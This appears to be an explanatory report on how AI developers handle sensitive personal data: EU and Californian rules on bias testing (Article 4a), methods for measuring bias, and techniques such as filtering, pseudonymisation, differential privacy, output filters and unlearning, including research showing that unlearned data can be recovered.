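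The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, however, favours collecting less data. Van Bekkum suggests that developers test on a sample instead of the full dataset, but the bank should not shrink both groups equally. If it keeps all 100 people in group B and only 300 of the 900 in group A, the margin of error on the gap rises only from about 10.0 to 10.6 points. The bank can therefore avoid collecting data on most of the majority but needs data on nearly everyone in the minority, so the people the test is meant to protect bear more of the privacy risk.

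### Correcting the gap

Once the bank has found the gap, it can change the cut-off without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose a separate cut-off for each group so that creditworthy people in every group have the same chance of approval. For instance, the bank might approve scores above 650 in group A and above 620 in group B.

The bank would then need to know the ethnicity of every future applicant, not just of the people in its test. In the EU, a fully automated decision based on ethnicity would also have to meet the GDPR's special rule on sensitive data. An applicant in group A with a score of 640 might sue for discrimination. Other corrections need sensitive data only during development. The bank can collect more examples from group B, drop a misleading factor or, as in the health case, predict something else.

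### The 2024 permission, Article 10(5)

EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds. Van Bekkum notes that four of them (disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation) are also special categories under the GDPR. Gender and age are not, so a bank can compare men with women without an Article 9 exception.

For the other four, it needs one. *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius), written before the AI Act, concluded that consent would often be invalid because job applicants may feel they have to agree. It also concluded that no law then in force authorised such tests.

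In 2021 the Commission proposed an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The proposal, quoted in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), covered "monitoring" as well as detecting and correcting bias. Lawmakers removed monitoring from the version they adopted in 2024 as Article 10(5) of the AI Act. Van Bekkum thinks they wanted to prevent providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

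That version had serious gaps. It did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, although bias often depends on where and how they use it. It also covered only bias in the datasets used for development, and only for high-risk systems. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze, a Dutch dating app, that it could and had to change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk, so Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze use its members' ethnicity to do so.

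Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers deleted it six days earlier and replaced it with Article 4a.

### The conditions of Article 4a

The Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the six conditions of Article 10(5) almost word for word. A company may process special category data only "to the extent strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction", and must meet all of these:

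- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A company usually needs some real records to generate realistic ones, so it may need the permission for that step too.
- (b) Technical limits restrict reuse, and the company protects the data with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
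- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a 2026 paper on hiring systems, suggests logs of who looked at the data, when and why.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
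- (f) The company's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (d) may cause the most trouble. Read strictly, it would stop a bank from giving applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, and perhaps from storing it with a cloud host. A host that only follows the bank's instructions is arguably not another party, but the wording is unclear. Condition (e) is difficult for models that change often, because the bank may have to collect the data again after each major update to find out whether the bias has returned.

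### Who may use it, and when

The first paragraph of Article 4a covers providers of high-risk systems, as before. The second extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, so Breeze could now rely on it. The second paragraph probably also covers bias that comes from an algorithm's design or from the way people use it, because it is not limited to bias in datasets. It applies only if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and it does not create a duty to test for bias.

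Recital 9 of the signed text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the extension with the example of tools that score applications for public permits. Such tools can shut some groups out of public services even when the law does not class the tools as high-risk.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 dropped the word "strictly" and required only that the processing be necessary, presumably to make the permission easier to use. Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording. According to recital 9, the wider permission must have the same limits as Article 10(5) so that it complies with Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception for substantial public interest. Van Bekkum explains that the CJEU requires a strictly necessary measure to be precisely defined and the least intrusive one that works. A bank that records every customer's religion "to ensure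 fairness" would fail that test, while one that asks 400 applicants for their ethnicity to investigate one suspected gap has a reasonable chance of passing.

Article 4a has an odd start date because it belongs to Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, more than a year before lawmakers wrote the article. According to Recital 9, they wanted providers to be able to prepare for their duties. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that ran tests before the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 might argue that Article 4a covers those tests retrospectively, but it would have to show that it met all six conditions at the time.

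A company also needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Writing about the 2024 version, van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible basis, since the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data. Breeze and the permit office cannot use this basis, because the AI Act does not oblige them to test. Breeze would probably have to rely on legitimate interest, which gives its members a right to object. If many members of one group objected, the remaining data might no longer represent that group.

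### What California permits

A Californian company can ask its customers or job applicants for their ethnicity as long as it meets the CCPA's usual duties, including a risk assessment. It can probably include people in a bias test even if they have asked it to limit the use of their sensitive information, because the CCPA still permits using that information to check a product's quality or improve an existing service.

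The CCPA has no equivalent of condition (d), so the company can give the data to an outside auditor under a suitable contract. State employment regulations in force since October 2025 also give employers a reason to test automated hiring systems for bias, because evidence that they did so, or failed to, is relevant if a rejected applicant sues.

Federal law, however, prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, with some exceptions, including for mortgages. A Californian bank that wanted to repeat the test described above would therefore often have to estimate its applicants' ethnicity.

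### Does the permission invite mass collection?

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that their opinion kept shifting while they studied whether the GDPR needed a new exception. An exception would let companies test for discrimination, and people might trust the tested systems more. But merely storing someone's ethnicity or religion intrudes on their privacy, and hackers may steal the data. Some companies might also collect large amounts of sensitive data and claim they only wanted to audit their systems. And because methods for correcting bias were immature, people might take on these risks for little benefit. The two authors concluded that whether to add the exception was a political choice.

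On paper, Article 4a addresses the fear that companies will collect sensitive data under the pretence of correcting bias. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) finds that a company that collected sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then used them for something else would break both the AI Act and the GDPR. But Article 4a does not require a company to notify a regulator before it starts, and its reasons for collecting the data stay in its own records until an authority asks for them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had suggested that data protection authorities might supervise such projects in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out new systems. The 2026 amendment extended the permission to far more companies without adding such supervision.

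People who audit algorithms reply that refusing to collect the data also harms people. In the real case behind the student grant example, the auditors lacked ethnicity data and had to test for bias against other groups. Such tests can give a first impression, but they cannot establish whether an algorithm disadvantages a particular ethnic group. Auditors can also argue that a company with bad intentions hardly needs Article 4a, because it can infer ethnicity from names and postcodes. Van Bekkum now takes a more favourable view. He believes that developers might have prevented many past scandals if they had held the necessary data, though he still considers the permission limited.

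The auditors have the better argument for a single test on a few hundred people, but their argument is much weaker for a company that wants to keep the ethnicity of all its users on file in case a question comes up. Article 4a also does little for independent auditors, such as academics and journalists. They are usually neither providers nor deployers of the system they investigate, and condition (d) prevents the company from sharing its data with them.

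### Voluntary surveys

Condition (a) requires a company to consider other data first, and a company can measure bias in several ways while holding less sensitive information. The bank could invite applicants to state their ethnicity after it has made its decision. They would then feel less pressure, so their consent would more likely be valid.

The main problem is that some applicants are more likely to answer than others. Suppose half of the approved applicants reply but only a quarter of the rejected ones. Among creditworthy people in group B, 30 approved and 10 rejected applicants respond, so their approval rate appears to be 75% instead of 60%. In group A the rate appears to be 89% instead of 80%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. The bank can correct for this by giving more weight to the rejected applicants' answers, because it knows how many people it rejected. The correction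 is harder if rejected people in group B are less willing to answer than rejected people in group A.

### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

American lenders and regulators have often estimated an applicant's race by combining how common their surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of their neighbourhood. The method costs little and doesn't require asking applicants their race, but its errors distort the result.

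Suppose the software correctly identifies 70 of the 100 creditworthy people in group B, and wrongly places 45 of the 900 in group A in group B. The bank then sees approval rates of 68% for its estimated group B and 79% for its estimated group A, a gap of about 11 points instead of 20, because each estimated group contains people from the other. If the bank knows the error rates, it can calculate the true gap, provided the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, but they may not be. People with distinctive surnames in segregated neighbourhoods are the easiest to identify and may also face the most discrimination, in which case the method could exaggerate the gap. To learn the error rates, the bank needs a sample of people whose ethnicity it knows.

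A European bank would need an Article 9 exception for these estimates too, even when they are wrong. The CJEU has held that ethnic origin cannot be determined from a single criterion, which is another reason not to rely on surnames alone.

### Trusted third parties and encrypted computation

A statistics office or another trusted body may already hold the sensitive data. The bank could send the office a list of applicants and decisions. The office could match the list with its own records and return only the approval rate for each group, so the bank would never see an individual's ethnicity. Van Bekkum thinks that companies may receive anonymised data from such bodies despite condition (d). The office would still need its own legal authority to match the records, and the method wouldn't work in countries that don't record ethnicity.

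Encrypted computation can produce the same result without any single body holding all the data. In one simple version, the bank works with a university. Each applicant's phone records 1 if she belongs to group B and 0 if not, then splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it. For a 1, it might send 5,812 to the bank and −5,811 to the university. The bank and the university each add up the parts they received from creditworthy applicants whom the bank approved, then combine only their totals. The sum is 60, the number of creditworthy applicants in group B who were approved. Repeating the calculation for all creditworthy applicants, approved or not, gives 100, so the bank approved 60% of creditworthy applicants in group B.

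In a properly designed system, neither part reveals anything by itself. But the bank and the university could recover everyone's answers if they worked together, and a total based on two or three people could reveal their answers. Correcting the model is also harder than measuring the gap, because training on encrypted data takes much more computing. The parts are probably still personal data, at least while the two organisations could combine them, so a European bank should assume that it needs Article 4a. The method would help the bank meet condition (b), and the bank could argue that it also meets condition (d), since the university never learns anyone's ethnicity.

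## Finding, removing and disguising sensitive data

Developers can keep sensitive data out of a dataset, disguise what they keep, or try to stop a trained model from revealing it. Every technique misses something, and the most common ones search for names and numbers, so they don't detect statements about a person's faith or illness.

In Europe, the quality of these measures may help decide whether training on scraped data is lawful. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping say that the CJEU's reasoning about search engines in *GC and Others* can be relevant to special category data that a developer collects incidentally. The developer must take measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data, and analyse each case separately. According to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the expected measures range from filtering before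 collection to monitoring the model's outputs and, where necessary, unlearning.

### Excluding sources

Developers can exclude the riskiest websites before collecting any data. The EDPB suggests leaving out sites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data, presumably including patient forums and dating sites. It also suggests leaving out sites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Excluding a site takes little effort, and its pages don't have to be searched or cleaned later.

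But people mention sensitive facts on all kinds of sites. The cyclist disclosed her multiple sclerosis on a bicycle forum, which no sensible developer would block. News sites are another common source of sensitive data, and most developers want to keep them. Many site owners began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, too late for datasets built from older copies of their pages.

### Pattern matching

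The next step is to search the collected text for strings with a recognisable format. A regular expression describes such a format, for example three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits for an American Social Security number. Tools such as Microsoft's Presidio also use a small model to find people's names. The software deletes each match or replaces it with a placeholder.

If someone writes, "Since the chemo I've gone back to Mass, and my brother Tom can't stand it," Presidio would probably find the name "Tom". The sentence would still reveal that its author has probably had cancer and is probably Catholic, and the author's username may appear just above it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research that found similar disclosures in chatbot conversations, including sexual preferences and drug use, which the usual categories of identifying information capture poorly.

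The makers of large public datasets have mostly stopped at this step. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) reports that the makers of Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens, relied on regular expressions because they were fast. The makers of Common Corpus used Presidio with some patterns of their own. Both teams looked for identifying details and did not explicitly address sensitive ones.

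### The CommonPool audit

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined what such cleaning leaves behind by auditing DataComp CommonPool, a public index of 12.8 billion images and captions released in 2023. Its creators drew on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and warned that the index very likely contained sensitive data. Their download tool blurs the faces it detects unless the user turns this off. Users have downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller subsets of it, more than two million times.

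Nobody can inspect 12.8 billion images by hand, so the team downloaded a random 0.1%, or 12.8 million samples, in April 2025. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. The researchers used Presidio to search the captions and any text inside the images. It flagged 1.3 million captions as containing a name, but it made many mistakes, such as labelling random strings of digits as identity numbers, so they used it only to find candidates. They then narrowed these down with keywords and checked them by eye.

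The team found 142 samples that linked someone's full name to their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Of the 22 that concerned sexual orientation, eight came from news sites. If the part of the dataset they searched is representative, the whole dataset contains about 142,000 such cases. The true number is probably far higher, because the team searched mainly in English, used a fixed list of keywords and discarded names that did not consist of exactly two words, which would exclude a caption such as "Amira at her first Ramadan dinner".

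The team also found passports, credit cards with their security codes, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. A keyword search produced 3,634 possible job applications. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake, and the researchers matched 168 to real people with an online presence. They estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some of the 168 disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record.

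To test the face blurring, the researchers ran Amazon's Rekognition face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none, and 854 of those showed real people. This implies that CommonPool's tool leaves faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million images across the full dataset. Most of these faces are small, which makes the people harder to recognise. Even perfect blurring would not fully hide race and gender, since models trained on the blurred images could still predict them better than chance.

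CommonPool is a table of links, which complicates removal. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. But an image deleted from one site often remains on another, and anyone who has downloaded the dataset still has a copy.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can learn to recognise sensitive text from labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on a fixed format. It gives each document a label, such as "medical history", or a score, and the developer discards documents that score above a chosen threshold. A large language model can do this from written instructions. Dash and colleagues, for example, gave a model the Article 9 categories in its prompt when they studied ChatGPT's memory.

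Minamoto and colleagues tested several classifiers on Japanese web pages. They trained the classifiers on medical history, crime and disability, three of the groups that Japanese law lists as sensitive, but had too few examples to include religion or race. Language models labelled the training texts, of which 954 were sensitive and 8,586 were not.

The best classifier, a version of the language model ModernBERT, scored above 0.95 out of 1 on every measure on held-out parts of this collection. The researchers then ran it on about a million real web pages that mentioned a person's name, and two people checked a sample of the pages it flagged. Only about 46% were sensitive. Nearly all the others discussed illness, crime or disability without revealing such a fact about an identifiable person. The much larger model gpt-oss-120b did better, at about 70%.

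The classifiers had learned to recognise the topic of a page, which is easier than working out whom it describes. A name and an illness may be several paragraphs apart, and the software has to determine whether the illness is that person's. The researchers also looked only at pages with names, so their method would have skipped the cyclist, who wrote under a username. They did not measure how many sensitive pages the classifiers missed on the real web.

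The definition the Japanese team used excludes information that merely suggests a sensitive fact, such as the purchase of a book about religion. Under the CJEU's judgments, such information may count as sensitive if someone can deduce the fact from it, so a European developer would have the even harder task of detecting it too.

The team estimated that ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight graphics processors to read 184 million pages. A simpler classifier could finish within a day on eight ordinary processor cores, but only about 22% of the pages it flagged were sensitive. The researchers suggest using a fast classifier first, then a better model on the pages it flags.

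### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a developer has one billion documents, of which 0.5%, or five million, contain sensitive data. A filter that catches 95% of these removes 4.75 million and leaves 250,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995 million documents, it discards 9.95 million harmless ones. Even with error rates of only 5% and 1%, about a third of the documents it removes are sensitive.

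A classifier can do well in a laboratory and badly on the web partly because the share of sensitive texts differs. In the Japanese team's training collection, one text in ten was sensitive. The share is far lower on the web, so false alarms make up more of the texts the classifier flags.

A stricter threshold misses fewer sensitive documents but discards more harmless ones. If the filter caught 99% of the sensitive documents but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would leave 50,000 sensitive documents and discard almost 50 million harmless ones.

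The two-stage method can improve this trade-off. The first filter flags 14.7 million of the billion documents, and a slower model then reads only those. Suppose the second model correctly clears 90% of the harmless documents but wrongly clears 2% of the sensitive ones. The developer then loses about one million harmless documents instead of ten million, but keeps 345,000 sensitive ones instead of 250,000. Whether that is better depends on how much harm the extra 95,000 could do.

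### Whose texts disappear

A false alarm rate of 1% is an average, and some communities will lose far more than 1% of their texts. A filter trained to find religion and sexual orientation may flag almost every page of a website for gay Muslims, including its recipes and event listings, but almost none of a website about golf. In the Japanese results, one classifier similarly seemed to associate disability with welfare in general, and many of the pages it flagged were about caregiving and raising children.

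Cruder filters have had this effect. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues showed that the list of banned words Google researchers used to clean C4, a large web dataset, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. That list targeted obscenity, whereas a filter for sensitive data is designed to detect subjects that many minorities mention when describing themselves.

Removing sensitive data has drawbacks even when the data is correctly identified. If a developer deletes every first-person account of living with HIV, the model learns about HIV mainly from doctors and journalists, and may give worse answers to people who have the virus. The people who wrote the accounts also no longer influence how the model describes them, though some would gladly accept that in return for privacy.

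Replacing only the identifying details on a page would preserve more writing from these communities, if the software can find those details. Developers can also measure false alarms separately for each community before they run a filter. This creates a problem in the EU, because they first have to identify which texts come from, say, a religious minority.

### Pseudonymisation

A hospital's pseudonymised records still contain every diagnosis, usually on purpose, because a model can't learn to predict strokes from records that don't mention them.

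Pseudonymisation works best on tables, where names and record numbers have their own columns. In free text, other details may identify the patient even after names are removed, as in a note about "the only female pilot in the village". *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), which evaluates methods for cleaning text, therefore checks for 16 kinds of information, from health and sexual orientation to people's pets.

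Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remain personal for the organisation that holds the key to re-identifying people. Until recently it was less clear whether the data are also personal for a company that receives them without the key. If they aren't, the company needs no Article 9 exception to train on them.

### When coded data stop being personal: *EDPS v SRB*

The CJEU addressed this question in September 2025, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 the SRB placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular under resolution, a procedure that avoids ordinary insolvency. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under alphanumeric codes and kept the participants' identities to itself. Stalla-Bourdillon explains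 in *Between nuance and caution* that Deloitte could not even tell whether a comment came from one participant or several.

Some participants complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled his decision. According to the CJEU's press summary *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back. It held that an opinion always relates to the person who expressed it, and that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for everyone.

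The judgment, which Lexploria reproduces, sets two conditions for coded data to fall outside the law for a recipient. First, the recipient must not be able to undo the pseudonymisation. Second, the pseudonymisation must actually prevent the recipient from working out whom the data describe, including by comparing them with other information. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court noted that the regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

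PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes the Court's view that a method of identification does not count if the risk of identification "appears in reality to be insignificant", for instance because the law prohibits the method.

The second condition is a serious obstacle for many AI developers. A small laboratory that receives a table of ages, blood pressures and outcomes may have no way to identify anyone. A company that receives therapy transcripts and already holds a copy of much of the web has plenty of data to compare them with, and models capable of making the comparison.

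Whether coded data counts as personal data also depends on the recipient's role. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends coded extracts to a research institute, which decides for itself how to use them. The institute assesses from its own perspective whether the extracts are personal data. By contrast, a contractor that labels scans on the hospital's instructions must treat them as personal data because the hospital can identify the patients.

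Removing the names does not end the hospital's own duties. The CJEU judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's perspective when it collected the comments, regardless of what Deloitte could see. A hospital that shares coded records must therefore still tell patients who the recipients will be, and it needs an Article 9 exception to share the records.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous: no record isolation, no linkage and no inference. Broadly, nobody should be able to pick out one person's record, connect it with other data, or deduce something about the person from it. Data that meet all three criteria can safely be treated as anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, the newsletter digidata welcomes the focus on what each recipient can do but considers the procedure too burdensome to simplify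 matters much.

### Synthetic data

A developer can also replace real records with invented ones. The EDPB recommends considering this both before scraping and afterwards, for data already collected.

The simplest method is to invent records by rule. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) needed private data for an experiment in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* but could not lawfully publish real records. They combined 20 first names with 20 surnames to invent 400 people, and gave each a random year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. These records expose nobody, but the blood types are random, so a hospital could not use the records to learn which patients are at risk.

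More realistic synthetic records normally come from a generator trained on real ones, which may have memorised some patients' records. Rare cases cause the most trouble. If the real data include one 19-year-old with Parkinson's disease, the generator may leave her out, and then a model trained on its output learns nothing about people like her, or it may produce a near-copy of her record.

### Differential privacy

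Differential privacy, which limits any one example's influence on a model, has an exact definition. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Let S be all the models that would reveal the cyclist's diagnosis, D the dataset with her post and D′ the dataset without it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much her post can raise the chance of getting such a model. If ε is 0, her post makes no difference. If ε is 2, the chance can rise by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so a chance of one in a thousand without her post could become at most about 7.4 in a thousand with it. The term δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which developers set close to zero.

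The usual method changes the training process. At each step, the software calculates how each example would adjust the model's parameters, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments and adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands of examples, but the noise mostly hides details that appear in a single post.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google researchers trained in this way from the start, on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. They report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. To test for memorisation, they took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, exact or approximate, while every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some.

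The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of its size. The table shows its scores, in per cent, beside those of Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

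The researchers conclude that private training yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest in general knowledge, perhaps because the training method can't easily distinguish a fact that appears only a few times from a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes a related trade-off between protecting privacy and avoiding invented facts.

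VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. If seven sequences describe one woman's illness, the limit on the factor rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is no protection in practice. The actual risk may be far lower, but the formula no longer guarantees that. This matters in Europe because the EDPB's test for anonymous models is about the risk to each person.

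Some developers use differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model, because this takes less computation. This protects the fine-tuning data but not data the model memorised earlier.

### Output filters

An output filter checks a trained model's answer before the user sees it and blocks or rewrites anything that looks private. Developers can add one in days and update it as new problems appear. A filter that checks only for exact matches with the training data will miss paraphrases and translations, and one that checks only for telephone numbers will miss a diagnosis.

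Filters also leave the model itself unchanged. Hu and colleagues make the same point about methods that rewrite the user's question or adjust the choice of words at the end. Anyone who has the model can run it without these additions. An output filter therefore protects people much better when a company keeps its model on its own servers than when anyone can download it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. The developer supplies the model, the examples to forget and usually some examples to keep, and wants a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the examples to forget. Retraining from scratch without those examples would achieve this, but for a large model it costs far too much to repeat for every request.

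Many methods reverse ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters to make each example more probable. They adjust the parameters to make the unwanted examples less probable, and use the examples that should be kept to limit the damage to everything else the model has learned.

Hu's team tested five methods of this kind on their 400 invented people. After one method, the model answered questions about the postcodes it was supposed to remove with nonsense, but the researchers could still recover up to 97% of them. At each position, they picked the letter or digit to which the model gave the lowest probability. This worked because the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

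This attack requires access to the model's internal scores and some knowledge of how the developer made it forget. It also suits data with a fixed format, such as a six-character postcode. The result does not transfer directly to a diagnosis in free text, because a model can describe an illness in many different ways. Still, the researchers call their attack simple and far from optimal, and a company that releases its model publicly gives everyone the access the attack requires.

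Forgotten text can also return by accident. Companies often compress a model before deploying it, storing each parameter with less precision. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model and found that compression to four bits per parameter restored forgotten content, even when the model had passed its checks before compression. Compression to eight bits did no harm. No method combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

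Hu and colleagues, however, recovered little private information by compressing their models. The results may differ because Khan and Sohel's tests included news articles and biographies, whereas Hu's team used short, isolated facts such as postcodes. Sensitive facts on the web more often resemble the biographies.

Researchers can also exaggerate such failures. Retraining a model on the forgotten facts teaches it those facts again, so its later answers can't show whether they were still there. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes a fairer test: retrain the model on some of the forgotten material and test it on the rest, then do the same with a model originally trained without any of it. If the first model recovers systematically faster, it probably still held some of the information.

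*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that research on unlearning is still at an early stage. According to the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) acknowledges in its web scraping guidelines that developers can't easily make a model unlearn data. A developer that must be certain a diagnosis is gone still has to delete it from the dataset and train the model again.
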